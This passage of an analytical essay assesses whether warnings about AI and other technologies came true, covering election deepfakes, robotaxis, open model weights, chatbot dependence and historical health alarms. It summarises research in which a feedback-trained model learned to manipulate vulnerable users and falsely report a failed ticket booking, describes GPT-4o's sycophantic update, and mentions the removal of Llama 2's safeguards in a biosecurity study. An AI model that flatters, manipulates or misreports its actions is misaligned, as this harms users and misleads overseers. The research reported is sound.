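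This evidence helps show whether AI caused the harm more than how large the harm was. If a forger could have produced the same lie for $200, the AI generator added little to the harm. This argument is strongest for single items. The fake Biden call took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and an impersonator's fee would hardly have stopped the political consultant who ordered it. AI would make more difference to someone who wanted a thousand different recordings, which would cost about $1,000 with AI but hundreds of thousands of dollars with impersonators. The higher price would deter many people who could afford $1,000. But nobody found a campaign on that scale in 2024.

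Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they had taken a side in the dispute they were judging. They concede that the database may be missing many cases. Another list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023.

The Turing Institute counted cases by monitoring public sources during the campaigns. It confirmed 16 viral AI fakes in the British election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 27 in the British, French and European Parliament elections together, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). It found "far higher" but still moderate volumes in the American campaign, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).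 In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told the British parliament in January 2025 that the researchers had found no conclusive evidence that AI material meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He said this was mainly because there was little of it compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and because those who saw it often agreed with it already.

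The Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, reached the same conclusion about the United States in *Part V*, using 42 weeks of data.

IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers 215 incidents, a much larger count than these, and reports that 80% of the 50 countries with competitive national elections had at least one. The larger count doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because an incident here can be any use of generative AI, and candidates and parties produced a quarter of them. IPIE also notes that 69% of the incidents "were described as" harmful, but that figure counts descriptions and doesn't measure what voters did.

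None of these studies measured votes directly, so the best evidence that the effect was small is older research on persuasion. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and the effects were tiny, so a deepfake that someone sees once would have to be more persuasive than all those adverts to have a larger effect.

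Even so, a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't prove there was none, especially in a close race. The most worrying case came from Slovakia in September 2023, when a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote went viral shortly before polling day. His party lost by about five percentage points, so to decide the result the recording would have had to move about one in forty of all voters from his party to the winner. That seems unlikely, but nobody ran a study that could rule it out.

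| Prediction about 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People would use AI fakes in campaigns | Right, but it had already happened |
| AI fakes would flood the campaigns | Overstated |
| AI fakes would decide a national election | Probably a false alarm, though no study could exclude a small effect |
| Sora would sway the American vote | Void |
| Deepfakes would be used to harass people | Right |
| Voters would stop trusting genuine material | Some confusion, of unknown size |

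The conclusion about harassment is based on deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom told reporters it had distressed them. Stockwell suggests that more such cases could discourage women from standing for election. Anyone who looks only at election results would miss this harm.

### Trust, safeguards and the missing harm

One good defense of the 2024 warnings is that the main harm was to trust, and that this harm builds up slowly and doesn't show in vote counts. Stockwell reports that some users could not tell whether election material was real. PetaPixel, summarizing the Financial Times, adds that social media users were more likely to mistake real photos for AI than the reverse. If voters come to doubt genuine evidence, a politician can dismiss an embarrassing recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

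That effect is hard to measure across a country because there is no similar country without deepfakes to compare it with, but parts of it can be tested. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Some read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician, and some also saw the politician call it misinformation. The denial won back support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Repeating the experiments every year could show whether false denials start to work against video too.

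The cause of any loss of trust is also unclear. During the British campaign, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. Stockwell argues that exaggerated talk about AI threats created the conditions for such rumours. The warnings may therefore have caused some of the damage they predicted.

The other reply is that safeguards worked. OpenAI refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates in the month before the American election. Fact-checkers quickly exposed the best-known fakes, and *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) gives the Biden call and deepfakes in Taiwan as examples. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices, and fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million. Nobody repeated such a call on that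 scale. If CCDH's forecast depended on nobody taking urgent action, part of it may not apply.

CCDH's own results suggest that refusals like OpenAI's don't fully explain why so few fakes mattered that year. Four out of five attempts to clone a politician's voice worked in May, and Midjourney failed half of its tests after promising to do better. Someone whom OpenAI turned away could have used another tool. Since fakes were that easy to make, something other than supply probably limited their effect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one explanation. Influencers, consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, because a hidden fake carries legal risks and could ruin their reputation.

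### Elections in 2025 and 2026

A forecast that failed in 2024 could still come true as the tools improve. PetaPixel attributed the weak effect of AI pictures that year largely to their not looking real enough, and they have been getting more realistic.

In Ireland, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a partner group collected 172 false or misleading posts from the six weeks before the presidential election of October 2025. They separately found 43 election posts that used generative AI, only 14% of which were labelled as AI. Most looked crude. The exception was a video, posted three days before the vote, that imitated a report by the national broadcaster and announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and the election was off. It lacked many of the usual signs of AI, according to the institute's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025). The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* describes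 this video and fakes in the Dutch election that week as a step towards the future experts had warned about. Connolly won with about 63% of the valid vote, so the video didn't decide the election, though it might have in a close one. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, also describes more sophisticated fakes that year, including some meant to reduce turnout.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a bigger test. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political adverts made or altered with AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the totals at 220 adverts and $137 million by mid-October. According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), campaigns had spent almost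 nothing on such adverts in the previous cycle, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The prediction that AI would become a normal campaign tool has come true. The main users were campaigns and their allies, who could afford to put their fakes on television. Most of the spending that the Wesleyan project had counted by September went on pro-Republican adverts.

Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. The election result alone can't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, because Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, or the fakes might have helped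 him by angering his supporters. A campaign could test the ads' effect by showing an AI advert in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary one in others, then comparing the votes.

Outside groups were still warning in the weeks before the 2026 US midterms. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even content they had made themselves. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes these results and a case OpenAI had disclosed that month, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the outlets published them. Simon and Altay's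 argument that people rely on trusted sources is less reassuring here, because a false article in a real newspaper has the paper's credibility behind it, unlike a deepfake from an anonymous account.

Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts are again worried that voters will start to doubt what is real. It is too early to judge that claim for 2026, and Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still describe the technology's effectiveness as a fundamental open question.

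### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Warnings about robotaxis are easier to check than warnings about elections. Firefighters can see a car blocking a fire engine, and companies have to report crashes, while election studies have to infer what voters would otherwise have done. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies already ran driverless cars in the city. The vote is a borderline case of a launch because it expanded the service without changing what the cars could do.

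The city's fire and transport agencies had objected for months. In filings to the commission, transport officials described cars that stopped without warning and blocked traffic and buses, and they asked for a gradual expansion. In January, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses. By August, the fire department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time" and that her crews could not look after a robotaxi while fighting a fire.

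These objections can be read as two forecasts, one that robotaxis would keep obstructing emergency crews, and more often as the fleets grew, and the other that they would injure people. The agencies were less definite about injuries. They mostly argued that the companies lacked the data to call the cars safer than human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, agreed that there was not yet enough data. A fair criterion for the injury forecast is whether the cars hurt people more often than human drivers would over the same distance.

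| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction of emergency crews | Hit, within days | Right about the kind of harm; size unknown |
| Injury | One severe case, partly due to another driver; rate unsettled | False alarm on the best available figures |

Four days after the vote, according to the fire department, two stopped Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who later died. Cruise said the ambulance had room to pass, and nobody has shown that any delay caused the patient's death. On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring the car's passenger. At the state's request, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

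The worst injury came on 2 October, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then mistakenly dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. No agency had predicted anything like this. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, less than eleven weeks after the vote, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi business. Cruise drove too few miles for anyone to compare its rate of severe injuries with that of human drivers.

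Waymo has driven much further. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo has an interest in this result, and it chose the human drivers for the comparison, whose crash rate is hard to estimate because many people never report minor crashes. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

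The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would have been between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo drove, which is too few to measure a difference precisely.

Crash rates also don't measure obstruction, such as a car stopping in front of a fire station. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars halted at darkened traffic lights in San Francisco and blocked the streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Paid freeway rides are newer than the service the commission approved in 2023, so the ban doesn't strictly count towards the agencies' forecast. But it does show the weakness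 they complained about, that the cars cope badly when officials take over a road.

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week across its cities. If one ride in 100,000 obstructed an emergency crew, there would be more than five cases a week. Nobody publishes a complete count of Waymo's cases, and until someone does, nobody can properly judge whether the agencies' forecast got the scale of obstruction right.

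### Openly released model weights

Some of the most serious warnings of 2023 were about models whose makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep it even if the maker stops releasing it. Critics feared that this would help someone kill a very large number of people.

In October 2023 a group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal and colleagues, 2023). Participants posed as attackers and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. The group concluded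 that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would help more people acquire pandemic agents, however strong the models' original safeguards were.

The experiment showed that users could strip out Llama 2's safeguards, and other researchers have since done the same with many open models. It had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it did not show that Llama 2 made an attack easier. Even with instructions, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

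As of December 2026, there is no publicly known mass-casualty attack in which an open model gave essential help. Governments might keep a foiled plot secret, but a death toll in the thousands would be hard to hide, so it seems safe to say the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened.

Three years without such an attack do not make the warning a false alarm. Gopal and colleagues wrote about "future" models without saying how capable those models would be or when they would exist. If the yearly chance of an attack were 10%, three years would pass without one 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). If it were 50%, that would happen only 12.5% of the time. The lack of an attack is therefore strong evidence against the view that one was imminent, but hardly any evidence against the view that the risk was small but terrible. Some forecasters give yearly probabilities of biological catastrophe, which makes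 it possible to tell these two views apart.

Undated warnings can also make a group's record look better than it is. Suppose a group makes ten and two come true within five years. A scorer who waits for events to settle each one will find two hits, no false alarms and a precision of 100%, because the other eight have no deadline after which they count as wrong. The record should list those eight as open. Preferably, the scorer would ask the group to agree to a date and a criterion. A warning about open weights, for example, could be scored on whether an official inquiry finds by the end of 2030 that a model with published weights gave essential help to an attacker who killed more than 100 people. A group that thinks the danger is real but further off could choose 2040, which would show readers its timescale.

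## Harms that came without a specific warning

A scorer who starts from warnings will miss any harm that nobody predicted. To find those harms, the scorer has to list the harms that followed a set of launches, then search for warnings dated before each launch. Finding none doesn't rule out a private warning to the company. The bigger difficulty is that the scorer already knows what went wrong when the search begins.

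### Hindsight and remembered warnings

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once you know it happened. Suppose a teachers' union had written that the talking tutor "raises questions about pupils' wellbeing". That sentence would look like a forecast of illness if a pupil later fell ill after following the tutor's diet advice, or of loneliness if a pupil gave up seeing friends to talk to the tutor.

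A selection error can occur even earlier, when someone decides which warnings to collect. Suppose groups publish 200 warnings and 20 come true. A journalist who looks for who predicted each of the 20 harms will find 20 accurate warnings and no inaccurate ones, although only 10% of the groups' warnings were accurate.

Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) profiles five researchers whose concerns the industry had neglected. Two of them, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured how often facial-analysis software misclassified people, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. Anyone could have confirmed that hazard at the time, without waiting for later events. But the article covers only researchers whom events seemed to have proved right, so it can't show how often researchers like them are right.

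### Sampling by launch

A scorer can largely avoid both problems by choosing the launches before looking at any harms or warnings. For example, the scorer might include every launch by five named companies in 2024 and 2025, and allow a year after each one for harm to appear.

1. List every launch in the period, including the ones nobody complained about.
2. Fix the kinds of harm to look for.
3. Have one team search for harms after each launch without reading any warnings.
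4. Have a second team search for warnings dated before each launch, without telling them which launches did harm.
5. Have two coders decide which warnings named which harms.

The second team will have heard of the most famous harms anyway. They should use the same search terms and spend the same time on every launch, so that they don't search harder for launches they know caused harm.

Serious harms are rare, so the sample of launches has to be large. If 5% of launches lead to a serious harm, 100 launches will give only about five. If researchers found warnings for three of those five, the true share of harms that had warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A sample of 600 launches would give about 30 harms, but searching for warnings about all 600 would take a long time.

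A cheaper method is to search all 30 harmful launches and a random 60 of the 570 harmless ones. Each harmless launch in the sample then stands for 9.5 launches. Suppose the team finds a warning for 12 of the harmful launches and 6 of the harmless ones:

share of harms warned of = 12 / 30 = 40%

estimated false alarms = 6 × 9.5 = 57

precision = 12 / (12 + 57) = about 17%

Someone who forgot to multiply by 9.5 would get 12 out of 18, or 67%. A more extreme form of the same mistake makes a collection of remembered warnings look impressive.

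### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Nobody has published a sample like this for AI products, but the deaths and lawsuits involving chatbots show how hard step 5 would be. People had worried about emotional reliance on chatbots for decades. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a simple chatbot called Eliza and was disturbed by how quickly people grew attached to it. He wrote that short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

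*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied the concern to modern systems a year before ChatGPT came out. The paper argues that people may credit a fluent chatbot with empathy or a stable identity, and can respond to it socially even when they know it isn't human. It gives requests for psychotherapy as an example of reliance that could have harmful knock-on effects. Its account of how the harm might arise is sound, but it covers every conversational product and doesn't mention deaths.

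Three warnings from 2023 were more specific. In February, Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued in an editorial that chatbots such as ChatGPT could trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. In September, Public Citizen published *Chatbots Are Not People*, a long report on human-like chatbots.

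| Warning | Product | Users | Worst harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | Any conversational language model | Anyone who treats it as human-like | Unsafe reliance, such as for therapy |
| Italian authority | Replika | Children and emotionally vulnerable people | "Increased risks" |
| Østergaard | Chatbots such as ChatGPT | People prone to psychosis | Delusions |
| Public Citizen | Human-like chatbots, with Character.ai and Replika among the examples | Young, older and mentally ill people | Self-harm and harm to others |

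Public Citizen's 2023 report came closest to naming the product, the users and the severity. Five months later, in February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.ai. When the New York Times reported his death that October, Public Citizen referred back to its report in *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*. Its claim to have given a warning is more accurate than the Consumer Federation of America's later summary of its Grok letter, because the 2023 report does contain the warning.

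Still, the report never predicts that a teenager using Character.ai will die. It mentions self-harm in a passage about conversational systems in general, and introduces Character.ai elsewhere as a start-up with more than two million users who reportedly stayed for at least 29 minutes a visit. The group was also partly describing harms that had already happened. Earlier in 2023, a Belgian man had taken his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

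The Character.ai app was already public when Public Citizen wrote its warning, so the app's original release still counts as a miss unless an earlier specific warning turns up. The record should also show that the warning came before the death, when the company still had time to act on it. The company, Character.AI, introduced restrictions for users under 18 in October 2025.

The cause is also unsettled. Setzer's family sued the company, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, a health paper, states only that the chatbot's engaging design and weak safeguards "may have contributed" to a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit is evidence of what a family believes, so a scorer should wait for a finding before marking the cause as correct.

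Google's AI safety experts reportedly warned executives as early as December 2022 that users who became emotionally attached to chatbots risked "diminished health and well-being". Like the staff warnings at X, this came from insiders, so it doesn't count towards the record of outside groups.

### Was Østergaard right?

Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that there were no verified cases when Østergaard wrote his editorial, which used imagined cases to illustrate the risk. After the editorial came out, Østergaard began to receive emails from users and relatives describing similar episodes. Dolan concludes in the headline that "it appears he was right".

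He seems to have been right about the kind of harm. In the psychiatric editorial *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) write that the hypothesis "appears to have turned into a reality", but they rely mainly on media reports and personal stories, and note that no study has measured how common the problem is. *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review, finds that no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused someone's delusions. People developing psychosis may talk to a chatbot because they are unwell. The chatbot may then make them worse, or it may only feature in delusions they would have had anyway.

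Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, but he calls his own opinion uninteresting until someone tests it. He has proposed clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. Until the claim is tested, a scorer should mark his warning as right about the kind of harm and leave the cause unscored. He didn't predict how large the harm would be or when it would occur, so those can't be scored either.

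### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers were skewed towards pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

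The update seems to count as a launch because it changed what ChatGPT encouraged people to do.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the company's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's specialists also chatted with the model in informal sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it.

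OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update liked it, and OpenAI gave these favourable numbers more weight than a few people's unease.

A bigger trial would probably not have helped. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used those ratings to judge whether the model had improved. If training teaches a model to flatter people and they enjoy it, the flattery will look like an improvement in the trial. Even a user whom the chatbot encouraged to make a reckless decision might have given it a thumbs-up.

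OpenAI believes the new reward was one of several changes that together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that an OpenAI model designer attributed unintended effects to the instructions that came with the update. These explanations are compatible, but only OpenAI has the data to determine how much each contributed.

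Tests of single answers can also miss this sort of fault. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that human-like chatbots do harm by changing someone's beliefs and attachments over a series of exchanges, even when each reply is warm and appropriate on its own. An anxious person who gets a hundred reassuring answers, each harmless by itself, may stop asking anyone else.

### Had any outsider foreseen it?

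Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how training on ratings could go wrong. The researchers had a small, safety-trained Meta model talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process.

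Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, because those users rewarded it for agreeing. In another test, it learned to report that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When only 2% of the users in therapy-style chats were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

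The simulation made this easier than it would be in real life, because the vulnerable users had background notes implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's flattery was also broad enough for the public to notice within days. Even so, Williams and colleagues had identified a likely cause of the problem and a reason ordinary tests might miss it.

They didn't name a coming launch, and could hardly have named this one. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A scorer who listed launches only from company announcements would have left it out.

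Outsiders can still warn about an unannounced launch by making a conditional forecast. Williams and colleagues could have written that if a company added thumbs-up ratings to a chatbot's training, there was a 70% chance that the new version would endorse users' harmful plans more often than the previous one. Anyone with access to both versions could have tested that. But outsiders would also have needed to know that the company had added the ratings, and OpenAI explained this change only after it had withdrawn the update.

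The update is best recorded as a hazard that no outsider specifically predicted, and as a miss only if someone can trace an injury to the few days it was in use. In its two statements, OpenAI described how the model behaved and conceded that such behaviour can cause distress, but did not identify anyone it hurt. Dolan notes that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, and links this to the update. But page views measure interest in the subject rather than harm, and the rise came after OpenAI had restored the old version.

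### Harms that Reddit users described

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for harms that press-based incident databases may overlook. The team, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A Google language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and summarized them. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

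The researchers compared the result with the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks led from MIT. Their list had four kinds of harm that the catalogue's categories lacked:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay
- companies training AI on their users' data without proper consent
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

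About 8,500 posts described such grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed, but Public Citizen's 2023 report describes a similar episode. Replika's users grieved after an update disabled intimate conversations with their chatbots, and a forum for them posted links to a suicide hotline. Anyone who remembered that episode could have warned OpenAI before August 2025.

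Rowe and colleagues tested their filter on 100 posts, half of which it had kept and half rejected. It had caught 97% of the harm posts in that sample, which implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was really about harm. In the full collection, however, rejected posts outnumber the others about nine to one:

harm posts kept = 70% of 575,000 = about 400,000

harm posts rejected = 1/50 of about 5.1 million = about 100,000

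share found = 400,000 / 500,000 = about 80%

This is a rough estimate, because it depends on a single misjudged post, and some of the 5.1 million posts were too short to qualify. Losing a fifth of the posts would matter little for a common complaint, because thousands of the remaining posts would still describe it. Rare harms are more likely to disappear, particularly at the sorting stage, where the researchers kept only the 20,000 most common of 43,000 problems. That cut could have removed a fault that had killed three people, while "user frustration" appeared in 45% of the posts.

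The posts also mix experiences with fears, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues say the effects of product changes were visible in the data within days. But they built their categories from all 18 months of posts, so they already knew which complaints had grown. A fair test would set the categories in advance, run the system every week and record what it flagged before anyone knew which complaints would grow.

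### A list of 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 risks that experts had described in 74 earlier lists and sorts them into 24 subdomains. One of these, "overreliance and unsafe use", includes emotional dependence on AI. Each earlier list covered only 8 subdomains on average, so a company that relied on just one list would typically miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

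By the researchers' count, the Reddit list fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and left out 3, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. People rarely post about harms that they can't connect to a product they use. The repository is better at catching those, but its breadth makes it almost useless as a forecast. Suppose someone treated it as a warning of all 24 kinds of harm for each of 100 launches, and 60 of those harms occurred:

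warnings = 100 × 24 = 2,400

misses = 0

precision = 60 / 2,400 = 2.5%

The base rate is also 2.5%, because the list's warnings apply equally to every product, from a companion app for teenagers to a tool that tidies spreadsheets. Slattery and colleagues didn't intend the list as a forecast, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture how likely or severe each risk is.

The repository would be more useful in step 2 of the sampling design, where a scorer needs a fixed list of harms chosen without the outcome in mind. The four extra harms from Reddit could go on the list for future launches. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders sort new risks into the same subdomains, so the two coders would need to check how often they agree.

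A group could also develop an entry into a specific warning. Before Character.ai's release, for example, a group might have started with "overreliance and unsafe use" and written that there was a 5% chance that a court or coroner would find within three years that the app had contributed to a child's death.

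## Whose warnings have proved right

A regulator who reads a warning that an app may contribute to a child's death will want to know how often its source has been right before. For AI products, nobody has yet scored enough warnings to compare campaigners with academics or testers. Warnings about older technologies give a partial answer, since most have had decades to prove true or false. Forecasting studies also help, because researchers collected probability estimates about AI before the outcomes were known and then checked whose estimates were accurate.

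### Thirty-one alarms from 1948 to 1971

Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, examined 31 American health alarms about subjects such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, contraceptive pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took them from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies from 1948 to 1971 and judged each one again with about 30 more years of evidence. According to Resources' review of the book, he found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, a precision (the share of warnings that were right) of 58%.

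Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared alone were also true more often than those that came when the news was already full of health scares. Press hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true. A company therefore has no reason to dismiss a warning because a group promoted it loudly, or to believe one because it was widely reported.

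With only 31 cases, a single judgement can matter. Suppose the warnings had split like this (the split is invented, but the totals are Mazur's):

| Source | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Officials and advocates | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Reclassifying one of the scientists' warnings from "true" to "false" would cut their precision to 73%, slightly less than twice 38%. The scientists would still be well ahead, so the direction of Mazur's result is more reliable than its size.

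Lawless's list also contains only alarms that became controversies. A reviewer for the library magazine Choice pointed out that there is no comparable study of warnings that were ignored and got little publicity but later proved true. If officials and advocates gave many of those, Mazur's figures understate how often they were right. His method may also favour scientists, because he relied on later research to decide what was true, and a hazard that scientists had already measured was probably more likely to attract the follow-up studies that could confirm it.

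Rachel Carson, who warned about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962), would have scored badly on both of Mazur's hallmarks. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her book also came out soon after two other scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Yet she was right that DDT harmed wildlife, and she drew on scientists' research. A scorer should therefore record the source of the evidence separately from who publicised it.

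### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, collected 88 cases that someone had described in this way, and accepted four of them as false alarms.

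Hansen and Tickner count a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities suspected a risk and imposed measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which it starts at 67%.

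They sorted the other 84 cases into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence supports the original concern | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | Evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | No authority restricted the activity | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
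| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |

About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the jury was still out.

The most expensive mistake among the accepted four may have been the American response to swine flu in 1976. In January a new strain infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey army base, killing one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and several theories about flu cycles suggested a major epidemic was due. President Ford consulted the country's leading flu experts, who unanimously supported vaccinating the whole population.

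The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. That implies 200 to 400 cases among the 40 million vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner argue that, even with hindsight, the decision was defensible on the evidence of the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and his committee never properly discussed the idea. A British team had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. The programme's backers included the sort of scientists Mazur's results would favour, so even good sources like these can be wrong.

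Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on it. Researchers later found that the way it caused cancer in rats did not appear to apply to humans. In the third case, American regulators were slow to allow irradiated food even though reviews kept finding it safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner accepted this as a false alarm only for consumers' health, because they had not found similar evidence that it was safe for workers.

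The fourth was southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before. Under a four-part verdict, the forecast was an overstated warning rather than a false alarm, because it was right about the kind of harm but wrong about its size.

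### Why four in 88 is not a false alarm rate

Calculating a false alarm rate requires a set of warnings, or at least of regulations, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hansen and Tickner started from critics' examples of bad regulation. If those critics found every mistaken precautionary measure from the same period, four mistakes would be 0.4% of 1,000 measures but 8% of 50. Nobody knows how many such measures governments took or how many mistakes the critics overlooked.

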